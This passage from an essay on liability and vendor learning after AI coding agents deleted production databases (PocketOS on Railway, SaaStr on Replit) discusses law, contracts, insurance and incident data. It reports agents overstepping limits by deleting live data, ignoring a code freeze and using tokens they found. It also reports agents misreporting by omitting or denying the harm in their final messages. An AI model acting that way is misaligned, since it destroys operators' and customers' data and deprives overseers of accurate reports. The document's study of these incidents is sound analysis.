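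The booking company's founder has less control than Crane had, but still has some. If a screen lists several tokens without explaining them, the founder has little basis for choosing between them. But the founder doesn't need technical skill to ask the provider where the backups are or to keep the agent away from the live database. It would be fair to blame the founder for never asking whether a second copy existed, but not for misreading a command.

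Elish's idea would apply best to an employee. Suppose the founder asks the salon's receptionist to watch the agent and press "approve". The receptionist didn't choose the agent, can't judge its commands and gains little from its work. If the agent then deletes the bookings, blaming the receptionist would protect both the founder and the vendor.

### What the operator and the suppliers owe

The best argument for holding the operator responsible is that the rental companies paid PocketOS to look after their reservations, some of them for five years. They didn't choose Railway or Cursor and had no way to check either, so it hardly matters to them which of PocketOS's suppliers failed. Crane wrote that some newer customers were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

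A lack of expertise doesn't remove this duty. Someone who opens a restaurant without knowing how to store chicken still has to answer to the guests who fall ill. The founder chose to sell bookings through software they couldn't check. They could have hired help, kept the old appointment book or limited the agent to staging.

The operator also needs a reason to take care. Only the founder knows which bookings matter most and how the company could manage without the database for a day. If suppliers paid for every loss, the founder would have less reason to test the backups.

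The suppliers' responsibility depends partly on who their customers are. A company that invites beginners to run live systems through an agent can expect them to misunderstand tokens and backups. A warning deep in the documentation may be enough for an engineer, but the newcomers on Railway may never have read such documentation.

Suppliers also know about dangers that the operator can't see. Railway had explained to another customer that month how API deletions differ from dashboard deletions, so it already knew that people confused the two. Crane had no particular reason to suspect a difference.

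The model vendor's share is harder to determine. Anthropic trained the model that produced the deletion request, but it did not issue the token or decide how Railway deletes volumes. A single incident doesn't show whether its models often use passwords they happen to find, but if they do, Anthropic is in the best position to notice this across many customers and correct it.

### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

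Lawyers and economists have a test that assigns a loss to the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it with the least money and effort. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the test well known in the 1970s. Making the least-cost avoider pay gives it a reason to take the precaution, which reduces the total spent on accidents and on preventing them.

Suppose a hosting provider has 10,000 customers like the booking company, and each year agents delete the live databases of 100 of them through the API. Each affected company has only an old backup and spends 93 hours re-entering upcoming bookings. At $40 an hour, that is $3,720 per company and $372,000 in total. These figures, like the costs and success rates below, are made up to show how the test works.

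| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost per year | Loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay every deletion by 48 hours | The provider | $50,000 | $334,800 (90%) |
| Find and replace broad tokens, three hours per company | All 10,000 operators | $1,200,000 | $223,200 (60%) |
| Keep a nightly export elsewhere, four hours per company | All 10,000 operators | $1,600,000 | About $358,700 (96%) |

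For this kind of accident, the provider is clearly the least-cost avoider. It can change its system once for everyone, while 10,000 operators would each have to learn about a danger that affects 100 of them a year. The delay would remain worthwhile until its cost rose almost sevenfold. Railway's real costs are unknown, but it made the change within four days of the PocketOS deletion, which suggests the change was not very expensive.

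Searching for tokens with broad permissions would be worthwhile only if it took each operator no more than about half an hour. How long it takes depends partly on the provider's design. A provider could help shorten the search by explaining each token on the screen where customers create it, and by listing old tokens with the date of their last use.

The nightly export costs more than it saves in the table, but it also protects against bad releases, human mistakes and the loss of the provider. Each company pays $160 a year for the export and saves about $3,590 each time it needs the copy. The export is worthwhile for any company that expects to lose its database, from any cause, more than about once every 22 years. The founder is the natural person to arrange it, because the copy has to be somewhere the provider doesn't control.

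The test therefore makes different parties responsible for different precautions. At PocketOS, Railway would be responsible for deletions taking effect immediately, and Crane for having no recent copy elsewhere. The test does not determine who can afford to pay or who deserves blame. It also depends on each party knowing which precautions exist, which non-experts often don't.

### The EU's new product liability rules

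The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones.

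Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Several provisions suit AI agents well:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough.
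- Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

This will help the founder very little, because only natural persons can claim and the booking company is not one. A founder who trades without a company is a natural person, but European Union law also excludes the destruction of data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately, so the loss of a calendar containing both haircut appointments and family birthdays would not qualify.

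| What the agent's mistake does | Would the Directive help? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the company's bookings | No, because the company uses the data professionally |
| Makes the bride pay more at another salon | Probably not, because this is a purely financial loss |
| Deletes private photos that customers keep in the service | Possibly, if the customers can't get them back free of charge |
| Deletes a note about an allergy, so that a hair dye injures a customer | Possibly, because this is personal injury |
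| Shows customers' bookings to strangers | No, but EU data protection law may |

In the cases with photos or an allergy, the founder's company could have to pay. The Directive counts anyone who develops a product or has one designed, even for their own use, as a manufacturer, and having an agent write all the code doesn't obviously change this. Courts still have to decide how the definition applies to a small company's booking site.

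The injured customer might also have a claim against the agent vendor, if the agent was defective and caused the harm. If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either. The founder's company could not reduce what it owes by showing that the vendor was also at fault. It could then try to recover some of the money from the vendor under national law. But the vendor might still rely on its contract with the founder to limit what it repays, because the ban on limiting liability by contract protects the injured person.

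The new rules might also make the founder liable for an older booking service, because a substantial modification, such as one that creates a new hazard, can make an existing product count as new. An agent that rewrites parts of the service every week could make such a change without the founder recognising it.

### California's law and a proposal in Congress

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers the founder as well as the vendor. If the bride sued the booking company in California, the company couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own.

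A commentary on the legal website Mondaq concludes that accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the AI. That goes further than the statute, which removes one defence but doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The bride would still have to show that the company owed her a duty and breached it. The company could present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. In a case like PocketOS, the operator could point out that the provider carried out deletions without a delay, and the provider could point out that the token was in the operator's files.

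The incident records would therefore matter much more in court than the agent's confession, because they could show who controlled what and who had received a warning. Before Railway restored the data, Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel. The recovery reduced what he could claim for, though his customers had already lost a weekend's work.

In October 2026, US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would put more of the burden on AI developers by making it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

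The bride is more clearly a third party than the founder, who uses the agent under a contract with the vendor. The CLAIM Act might therefore help the founder's customers more than the founder.

### Contracts and insurance

These laws offer the founder so little that what the founder can recover from suppliers depends mostly on the contracts with them. Standard terms for online software often make the customer responsible for checking the output and for everything done with the customer's login. They also commonly exclude compensation for lost data and lost profits, and limit other compensation to what the customer paid over a certain period, such as a year. Terms differ and change, so the founder should read the current ones from the agent vendor, the model vendor and the hosting provider.

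A limit of that kind can be very low. Suppose the founder pays $100 a month for the agent and $50 a month for hosting, and each supplier limits its liability to a year's fees. The founder could recover at most $1,200 from the agent's supplier and $600 from the hosting company, which together is less than half of the $3,720 it would cost to re-enter the bookings. If both contracts exclude lost data, the founder may get nothing.

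A non-expert founder may also be unable to keep a promise to review the agent's output. A vendor could sell an agent to people who can't read code and still cite the review clause after a loss. A court might not enforce the clause in every case, but a small company may not be able to afford to challenge it. If the vendor records the loss as user error, it may have less reason to change its product.

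The founder probably can't negotiate these terms, but can compare them before choosing a provider. A written promise about recovery is more useful than a larger refund, since the company mainly needs its bookings back. Crane demanded that providers publish such promises. The founder can ask how long the provider keeps deleted data, whether that includes data deleted by an agent, and how soon someone will respond on a Saturday.

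The founder could also use the company's contract with its customers to promise a refund of any deposit and the next free appointment if the system loses a booking. This would set a clear minimum that the company can afford, although consumer law may give customers further rights that the company can't exclude.

Insurance may cover some of the remaining loss, depending on the wording of the policy. A policy against hackers might not pay if the company's own agent deletes the data with the company's own login. The founder should ask the insurer, in writing:

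- Does the policy cover data that our own AI agent deletes or changes by mistake?
- Does it cover claims by our customers as well as our own costs?
- Does any clause exclude losses caused by AI?
- Do we have to keep backups or have a person approve changes, and what happens if we can't prove that we did?

The last question matters especially to an operator who uses auto mode. If the policy requires a person to approve every change to the live system, it may not cover the accident the founder fears most.

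## What vendors learn from failures and what they change

A failure usually has to pass through five steps before it changes a product. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent and report it. The vendor then has to class it as a defect rather than the user's mistake, and act on it. Each of the first four steps is less likely when the operator is not an expert.

### How failures get lost on the way

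Suppose in one year agents take 1,000 harmful actions on engineers' systems and 1,000 on the systems of people like the founder. The percentages in the table are made up, and each is a share of the cases left after the previous step.

| Step | Engineers | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| They trace it to the agent | 720 (90%) | 360 (60%) |
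| They report it | 216 (30%) | 54 (15%) |
| The vendor classes it as a defect | 130 (60%) | 16 (30%) |
| The vendor acts on it | 65 (50%) | 8 (50%) |

The non-experts' rate is at least half the engineers' rate at each step, but the differences multiply, so only an eighth as many of the non-experts' failures lead to action. A vendor that judged harm by its list of defects would conclude that engineers suffer eight times as much as non-experts, although both groups suffer the same amount.

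This matters little if one defect causes all 1,000 harmful actions, because 16 good reports are plenty to find it. Rarer defects are easier to miss. If a defect causes only 20 harmful actions a year, and each is equally likely to lead to a good report, the vendor has a 94% chance of recognising the defect at least once when the victims are engineers, but only a 28% chance when they are non-experts.

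A founder who notices a gap in the calendar may still not connect it with the agent, because a missing appointment looks much like one that a customer never booked. Agents also often fail to report the harm they cause. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

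People also blame agents wrongly. After an outage at Railway in May 2026, a customer wrote that Railway's agent had replaced a volume holding 433 megabytes of data with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). A week later, support staff replied that the data was still on the volume and that the outage had corrupted the database's log. They didn't say whether the agent had also attached an empty volume. A simple count of complaints about Railway's agent would have included this one.

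Reporting a failure can mean writing to up to three companies, which takes time the founder would rather spend on customers. The law rarely requires a report. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law covers a handful of leading developers and catastrophic harm. A salon's lost bookings would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

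The way a vendor classifies incidents can stop it from acting on a report that gets this far. Around February 2026, davidmreed, in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, told Railway that Terraform had deleted and recreated a service for reasons the customer didn't fully understand, and that the service's volume had been deleted too. Railway replied that it couldn't recover data after "user-initiated deletions, including those triggered by Terraform". By that definition the PocketOS deletion was also user-initiated, since the agent's request carried a valid token. A company that treats every authorised request as the user's decision will blame the customer for an agent's mistakes.

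### Leaving, complaining or staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called "exit", or by complaining, which he called "voice". When customers leave, the company loses money but learns little about what went wrong. Complaints can explain the problem, but making them takes effort and knowledge. Hirschman added that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the company then loses its best-informed complaints. If engineers stop using an agent that handles their databases carelessly, its vendor is left with the customers least able to explain what it did wrong.

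Both responses require the customer to know that something is wrong. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed the new part. An engineer who can inspect an agent's change to a database can judge its quality with use, but much of the same work is a credence good for the founder, so a bad change may cause neither exit nor voice.

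The founder may even leave a vendor because its agent is careful. An agent that stops to ask which database to use is more irritating than one that guesses, and the harm from a wrong guess may stay hidden for weeks. If non-experts switch to the agent that guesses, its vendor will see sales grow while the careful vendor loses customers.

Other signals are weak for the same reason. People approve well over 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. A satisfied reply is only slightly better evidence. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 sessions do hidden damage, and the founder confirms success in 90% of the harmless sessions and 80% of the damaging ones. A confirmation then lowers the chance of hidden damage only from 1% to 0.89%. If an engineer checks the database first and confirms only 20% of the damaging sessions, the chance falls to 0.22%, but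 the vendor receives the same "thanks, that works" either way.

A customer who stays is also hard to interpret, as Jason Lemkin's case shows. In a July 2025 post quoted by The Stack, he asked how anyone could use Replit in production if it ignored orders and deleted a database. Days later, when Replit's chief executive announced changes, Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!" (SFist, 2025).

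Lemkin kept building applications with AI tools of this kind. In one later article, SaaStr reports putting three into production in 30 days. In another, Lemkin counts more than ten and says the site serves over 500,000 users, but warns that the agent still makes things up every day.

Replit's accounts would show SaaStr as a loyal customer that had been spending $8,000 a month before the deletion. But a count of subscribers wouldn't show that SaaStr had also limited what it entrusted to such tools. It kept more than ten years of articles on its old website because it didn't trust any vibe coding platform with them, and the application whose database the agent deleted had still not launched.

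Lemkin also had an audience, so Replit heard his complaint whether or not he left. The founder of the booking company might stay even if dissatisfied, because leaving is difficult. The agent wrote all the code, the provider holds all the data, and moving either one is technical work that the founder would have to give to another agent.

### Two deleted volumes at Railway

On the evening of 13 April 2026, a Railway customer called antjanlaban had a database that wouldn't start because two volumes occupied the same place in it. The customer deleted one of them through the API, but picked the one that held the production data. In a post on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost*, the customer gave the volume's name, identifier and approximate minute of deletion, and asked for any copy, even a raw snapshot.

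A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent, because only deletions made in the dashboard came with the 48-hour window and an emailed restoration link. Some weeks later, a bot marked the thread as solved because nobody had written in it recently.

Eleven days after antjanlaban's deletion, the agent at PocketOS used the same API function. Crane was also told at first that Railway couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But his post went viral, Railway's chief executive dealt with him personally, and he got the data back. Within days, Railway made volume deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours. Railway wrote in *Changelog #0288* that it made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database.

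Publicity is the obvious explanation for the different treatment, but timing is another possible one. After a deletion, the data can stay on Railway's disks until an automatic clean-up removes it, so a quick request has a better chance. Crane reached the chief executive within ten minutes. The public thread doesn't show how soon antjanlaban wrote, but the employee who replied cited a rule and didn't mention a search for the data.

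Support staff may also not have known what the company could recover. In the thread *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (grygoriiperkhun9075, 2026), a customer asked about lost files in March 2026, and an employee replied that Railway did not "maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". A month later, Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps disaster backups for every customer. Both statements could be true in practice if support staff had no access to those backups. If so, Crane benefited from reaching someone who did.

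A third explanation is that the PocketOS deletion involved an agent. The April customer doesn't mention an agent and writes "I deleted the wrong one". An agent that deletes a volume without being asked could do the same to many customers, whereas a person confusing two volumes looks like an isolated case. Railway was encouraging people to connect agents to its platform, so it had good reason to change the API after PocketOS even if nobody had shared Crane's post. Several cases together, including the Terraform deletion in February, may also have led to the change.

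Publicity better explains the recovery than the change to the API. The new delay protects every customer and made sense on engineering grounds. But Crane's data came back from copies Railway already held, and the April customer had asked for such a copy. The public thread may be incomplete, though. The employee wrote that they were "responding here as well", and antjanlaban marked a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, as solved although it had no replies. The customer may only have been tidying up, or Railway may have helped in private.

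The April report was a better bug report than most people could write, but it got no further than the fourth step because the API had done what the documentation said it would. Two weeks later, Railway treated the same documented behaviour as a gap in its protection. A founder without technical skill would have found the report harder to write and would have had no better chance of changing the classification.

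The label "solved" is another weak signal. The bot gave it to the April thread, the Terraform thread and the thread about the lost files, though none of them shows that the customer recovered the data. A manager who looked only at the share of solved threads would count all three as successes.

### What vendors can see without a complaint

There is a good case that none of this matters very much, because vendors can read telemetry, the records that software keeps of its own use, without waiting for complaints. A vendor may know that a user interrupted the agent, repeated a request four times or rolled back a change two minutes after the agent made it. The founder sends these signals without knowing what a volume is or where to file a report. For example, Anthropic's comparison of serious harm in manual and auto mode sessions relied on automatic flags.

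The vendor's records can also correct a customer's diagnosis. In July 2026 a Railway customer asked for help in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* (2026) and said they had received no restoration email. Railway's bot found that the volume had not been deleted. It was still attached to the database and almost full, which pointed towards the real problem.

Inexperienced customers can also be better at finding dangers than experts. An engineer who sees that an application uses one database for both testing and live data will probably set up a second one without telling Replit. Lemkin had assumed the databases were separate, so his loss exposed a default that put every similar customer at risk. Abdelwahab likewise wrote that customers who arrive through agents do not always fit the assumptions behind Railway's API.

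In the first table's made-up numbers, about 13% of the engineers' failures reached the vendor's list of defects, compared with 1.6% of the non-experts'. But if non-experts run into a bad default more than eight times as often, the vendor will hear about it more often from them than from engineers. For example, if 100 of 10,000 engineers and 2,000 of 10,000 non-experts ran into it, the engineers would add 13 entries to the list and the non-experts about 32.

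A vendor can also turn one detailed report into a test that checks whether its next release repeats the mistake, before another user is harmed. Wang and colleagues turned public reports into 108 offline tests and sent each model's results to its developer. Rerunning the tests on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

These arguments are strong when the harm leaves a trace, but weaker when only the customer knows what should have happened. If the agent mistakes 300 bookings for duplicates and deletes them, the vendor's records show a successful command and a pleased founder. An automatic detector would have to distinguish this from ordinary work. Suppose 1,000 of a million deletions by agents are harmful. A detector that catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,500 alarms, of which fewer than 5% are real. Someone then has to ask the customers, and even the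 founder whose bookings were deleted may say that everything is fine.

Telemetry would probably have missed one failure at SaaStr. An agent wrote a calculator that estimates what start-ups are worth. It passed SaaStr's basic tests, but a rounding error made the results wrong by 37% for deals under $5 million. Finding the error took three weeks because it appeared only with particular inputs. During that time, the platform's records would have shown working software and no complaints.

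Each vendor's telemetry also covers only its own systems. At PocketOS, Cursor's program handled the task and the safety rules, while Railway received a valid request to delete a volume. Railway could see what was deleted but didn't have Crane's instructions, which Cursor held without knowing Railway's rules on backups. Replit is better placed because it supplies the agent and hosts the database and the application.

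Vendors can learn about deletions, crashes and hasty rollbacks with little help from the founder. They depend on the founder to tell them about errors in prices, dates and customers' records, which are also the errors that someone who knows the business can describe best.

### Fixing the model, the software around it or the undo button

Once a vendor accepts that a failure is a defect, it must choose whether to train the model to act differently, change the software so that the model's mistake does less harm, or leave both alone and make the damage reversible.

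Replit's chief executive announced a package of changes within 72 hours of the deletion, according to SaaStr. Railway's changes came almost as fast.

| Change | Replit after SaaStr | Railway after PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None announced | Not Railway's to change |
| Software around the model | Separate development and production databases, a planning-only mode, and access for the agent to Replit's documentation | A promise to make the choice of token clearer |
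| Undo | One-click restore that includes the state of the database | 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion through the API, with a delay on deleting the backups too |

Replit's most important change was separating the development and production databases. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, new applications start with a clean production database. The agent's changes go into the development database, and a person has to move them to production. This prevents a direct repeat of the deletion, even if nobody knows why the agent ran the command. The founder still has to check a change and decide when it is ready to move.

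Replit's planning mode lets a customer talk to the agent without risking any changes, but SaaStr noted that it doesn't enforce a code freeze, a problem it said every vibe coding platform has. The agent could still ignore instructions, although Replit had fixed the shared database that made this so damaging before.

Tom's Hardware had seen nothing that week from Cursor, which makes the agent PocketOS used, or Anthropic, which makes the model, about their part in the deletion. They may still have made changes. A model vendor can add a failure to its training or tests without mentioning it, and customers would find it hard to tell.

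The best public evidence on whether current products repeat such failures comes from tests by Wang and colleagues. They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten destructive incidents, three times each, with approval prompts switched off. In their version of the SaaStr incident, both products asked for permission before breaking the code freeze. Neither repeated the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club.

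Both products repeated one failure in every run. The agent copied files that were only placeholders for documents stored in Apple's cloud, checked that the copies matched, and deleted the originals. In the other nine incidents, neither product caused harm in 27 runs, which is reassuring, but with so few runs the true average rate of harm could still be as high as about 12%. Newer models have since replaced both. OpenAI's simulated workplace tests of GPT-6.2 also suggest that models are improving.

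Other fixes may still be more effective than better models. Across 108 tests and five models, Wang and colleagues found that differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. In their version of the SaaStr incident, the models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions when the software's tests shared the live database. When the software's tests used a temporary database, as they would after a change like Replit's, the records survived all 15 sessions. However, the five models were fairly similar, and a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better. On the 63 tests it could complete, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

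A provider can also change what the agent reads just before it acts. Wang and colleagues took the tests that each model failed most and added a note stating the hazard and its consequence after every tool output. For the SaaStr incident, the note said that running the software's tests would drop the production database. Harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions without the note. Adding it cut the rate to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for every other model. Repeating the user's rule helped much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. A hosting provider could put a similar warning in its replies to agents, such as "This volume holds the live database, and deleting it also deletes the backups." This would help even if the founder had never heard of the hazard.

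An undo button helps with the widest range of causes because it works whether the mistake came from the model, the token or the founder, though customers have to know what it can restore. It may also be the easiest change for a vendor to agree to, since nobody has to settle whose fault the deletion was.

In May 2026 a database command deleted a Railway customer's tables of bookings, customers and financial records. The customer, who ran a children's science business, cited Railway's statement on PocketOS in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) and asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, while here the volume was intact and the command had removed the contents of the database inside it. The technical difference is real, and the customer accepted it but added that the statement had arguably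 made Railway's protection sound broader than it was.

It was unclear which deletions the undo function covered. In June, whoszsubham (2026) reported in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* that they had deleted a live project with Railway's command-line tool while clearing out empty duplicates. Someone replied that deletions through the tool or the API were still immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab had written in April that all deletions could now be undone for 48 hours, but the promise in the changelog covered only volumes. Either the change didn't extend to deleting a whole project or the reply was out of date. Railway said its storage team was looking for the data, and the thread closed without a public result.

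*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes another customer who lost data in July after deleting a volume, even though this one had the 48-hour protection. The customer tried to attach the volume to another service, and Railway's tool reported success, but the files stayed inaccessible. To restore the volume, the customer needed to follow a link that Railway emails to the account's administrators. This was only test data, but the founder could lose live bookings in the same way. The founder could find out where the link arrives by deleting and restoring an unimportant volume on staging.

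### A report that a vendor can use

The founder can't decide how a vendor classifies a failure but can make a good report easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom name the model and its version, and seldom include the earlier conversation or the output that the agent read just before the harmful action. These gaps make failures harder to reproduce. Of the 12 incidents the researchers never reproduced, seven were destructive actions or cloud operations whose reports gave the harmful command but little about what led to it.

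A transcript supplies most of what is missing, and the founder doesn't have to understand it. The founder adds what no transcript contains, which is what they wanted and how the result differs from it:

> On Tuesday at 15:12 your agent deleted 300 bookings from our live database. I had asked it to make the calendar faster, not to delete anything. It told me the bookings were duplicates, but at least 40 were real appointments. I run a salon and am not a programmer, so I could not have judged the command. I have attached the transcript, with customers' names removed, and a list of my settings. Do you consider this a fault in your product? If not, what should have stopped it?

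The sentence about not being a programmer is useful evidence for a company that sells to beginners, even though it may look like an admission of fault. If many reports contain it, the vendor can no longer assume its users understand the commands. Answering the closing questions also requires the vendor to take a position, which is hard to do with an automatic reply.

The founder can send the same report to the hosting provider, starting with the time of the deletion and the name of the database, because recovery may depend on speed. If a bot closes the thread, the founder can reopen it. The founder can also submit the case to the public AI Incident Database, so others can learn from it even if the vendor does nothing. Crane's experience suggests that a public post may work even better, but few small companies can expect millions of readers.

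### Incident collections and the missing total

Several groups collect public reports of AI failures. These collections are good at showing that a kind of failure exists and how it happens. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes one devoted to agents. Of its 487 records, 92 are failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 safety tests, and found that every test involves an attacker. A vendor that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for failures without an attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong bookings during an ordinary clean-up.

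The collections can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted all the times agents were used. Percentages within a collection can also mislead. In the registry, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% for systems that wait for a person's approval. This difference isn't good evidence that approval prevents most harm, because the two groups of records come from different kinds of source. The records on approval systems consist almost entirely of weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or disclosed, which rarely involve a real victim. Only two describe an attack in the wild or an unprovoked failure, compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems.

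Trends are also hard to interpret, because incident counts depend on how much people use agents and how much attention incidents get. Wang and colleagues found 13 suitable incidents without an attacker in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which is about seven times the yearly rate. If people used agents ten times as much in 2026, harm per use fell by about 30%, but if they used them three times as much, it more than doubled. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that more public attention to AI produces more reports, and that individual incidents may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

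Incident records can be wrong or out of date. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 they checked, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Two collections also describe the PocketOS case differently. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an automatically written entry, records "significant data loss", and its summary records no recovery. The summary in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* says that Railway helped recover the data. Someone counting permanent losses could therefore get a different answer from each collection.

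In May 2026 the data security vendor Cyera published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a list of cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without any outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 7,246 public records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 188 cases, but the categories in their article add up to 218, and they don't explain the difference. Some incidents may fall into two categories. A month after Railway announced that it had restored everything, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data.

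Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) tied the danger of helpful agents to the launch of a product for guarding against them. Cyera's commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, and Halamish and Tokarev say that many incidents never become public. Their list is useful for finding examples, including 65 deletions of data, code or cloud resources, but it is poor evidence of how much danger an ordinary operator faces.

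Better figures would start from a narrower question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. In the founder's case, the question could be how many databases lose customer records in a year, out of all the live databases that non-experts' agents can delete. Public reports give a minimum for the losses, but only the vendors can count the databases even approximately.

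Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes could help show how often customers regret a deletion. Each volume a customer restores in that time represents a deletion someone regretted, whether or not they complained. If customers deleted 10,000 volumes through the API in a month and restored 50 of them, the rate of regretted deletions would be at least 0.5%. Railway could publish that rate without revealing anything about individual customers, and could compare the rate for deletions requested through its own agent tools with the rate for the rest.
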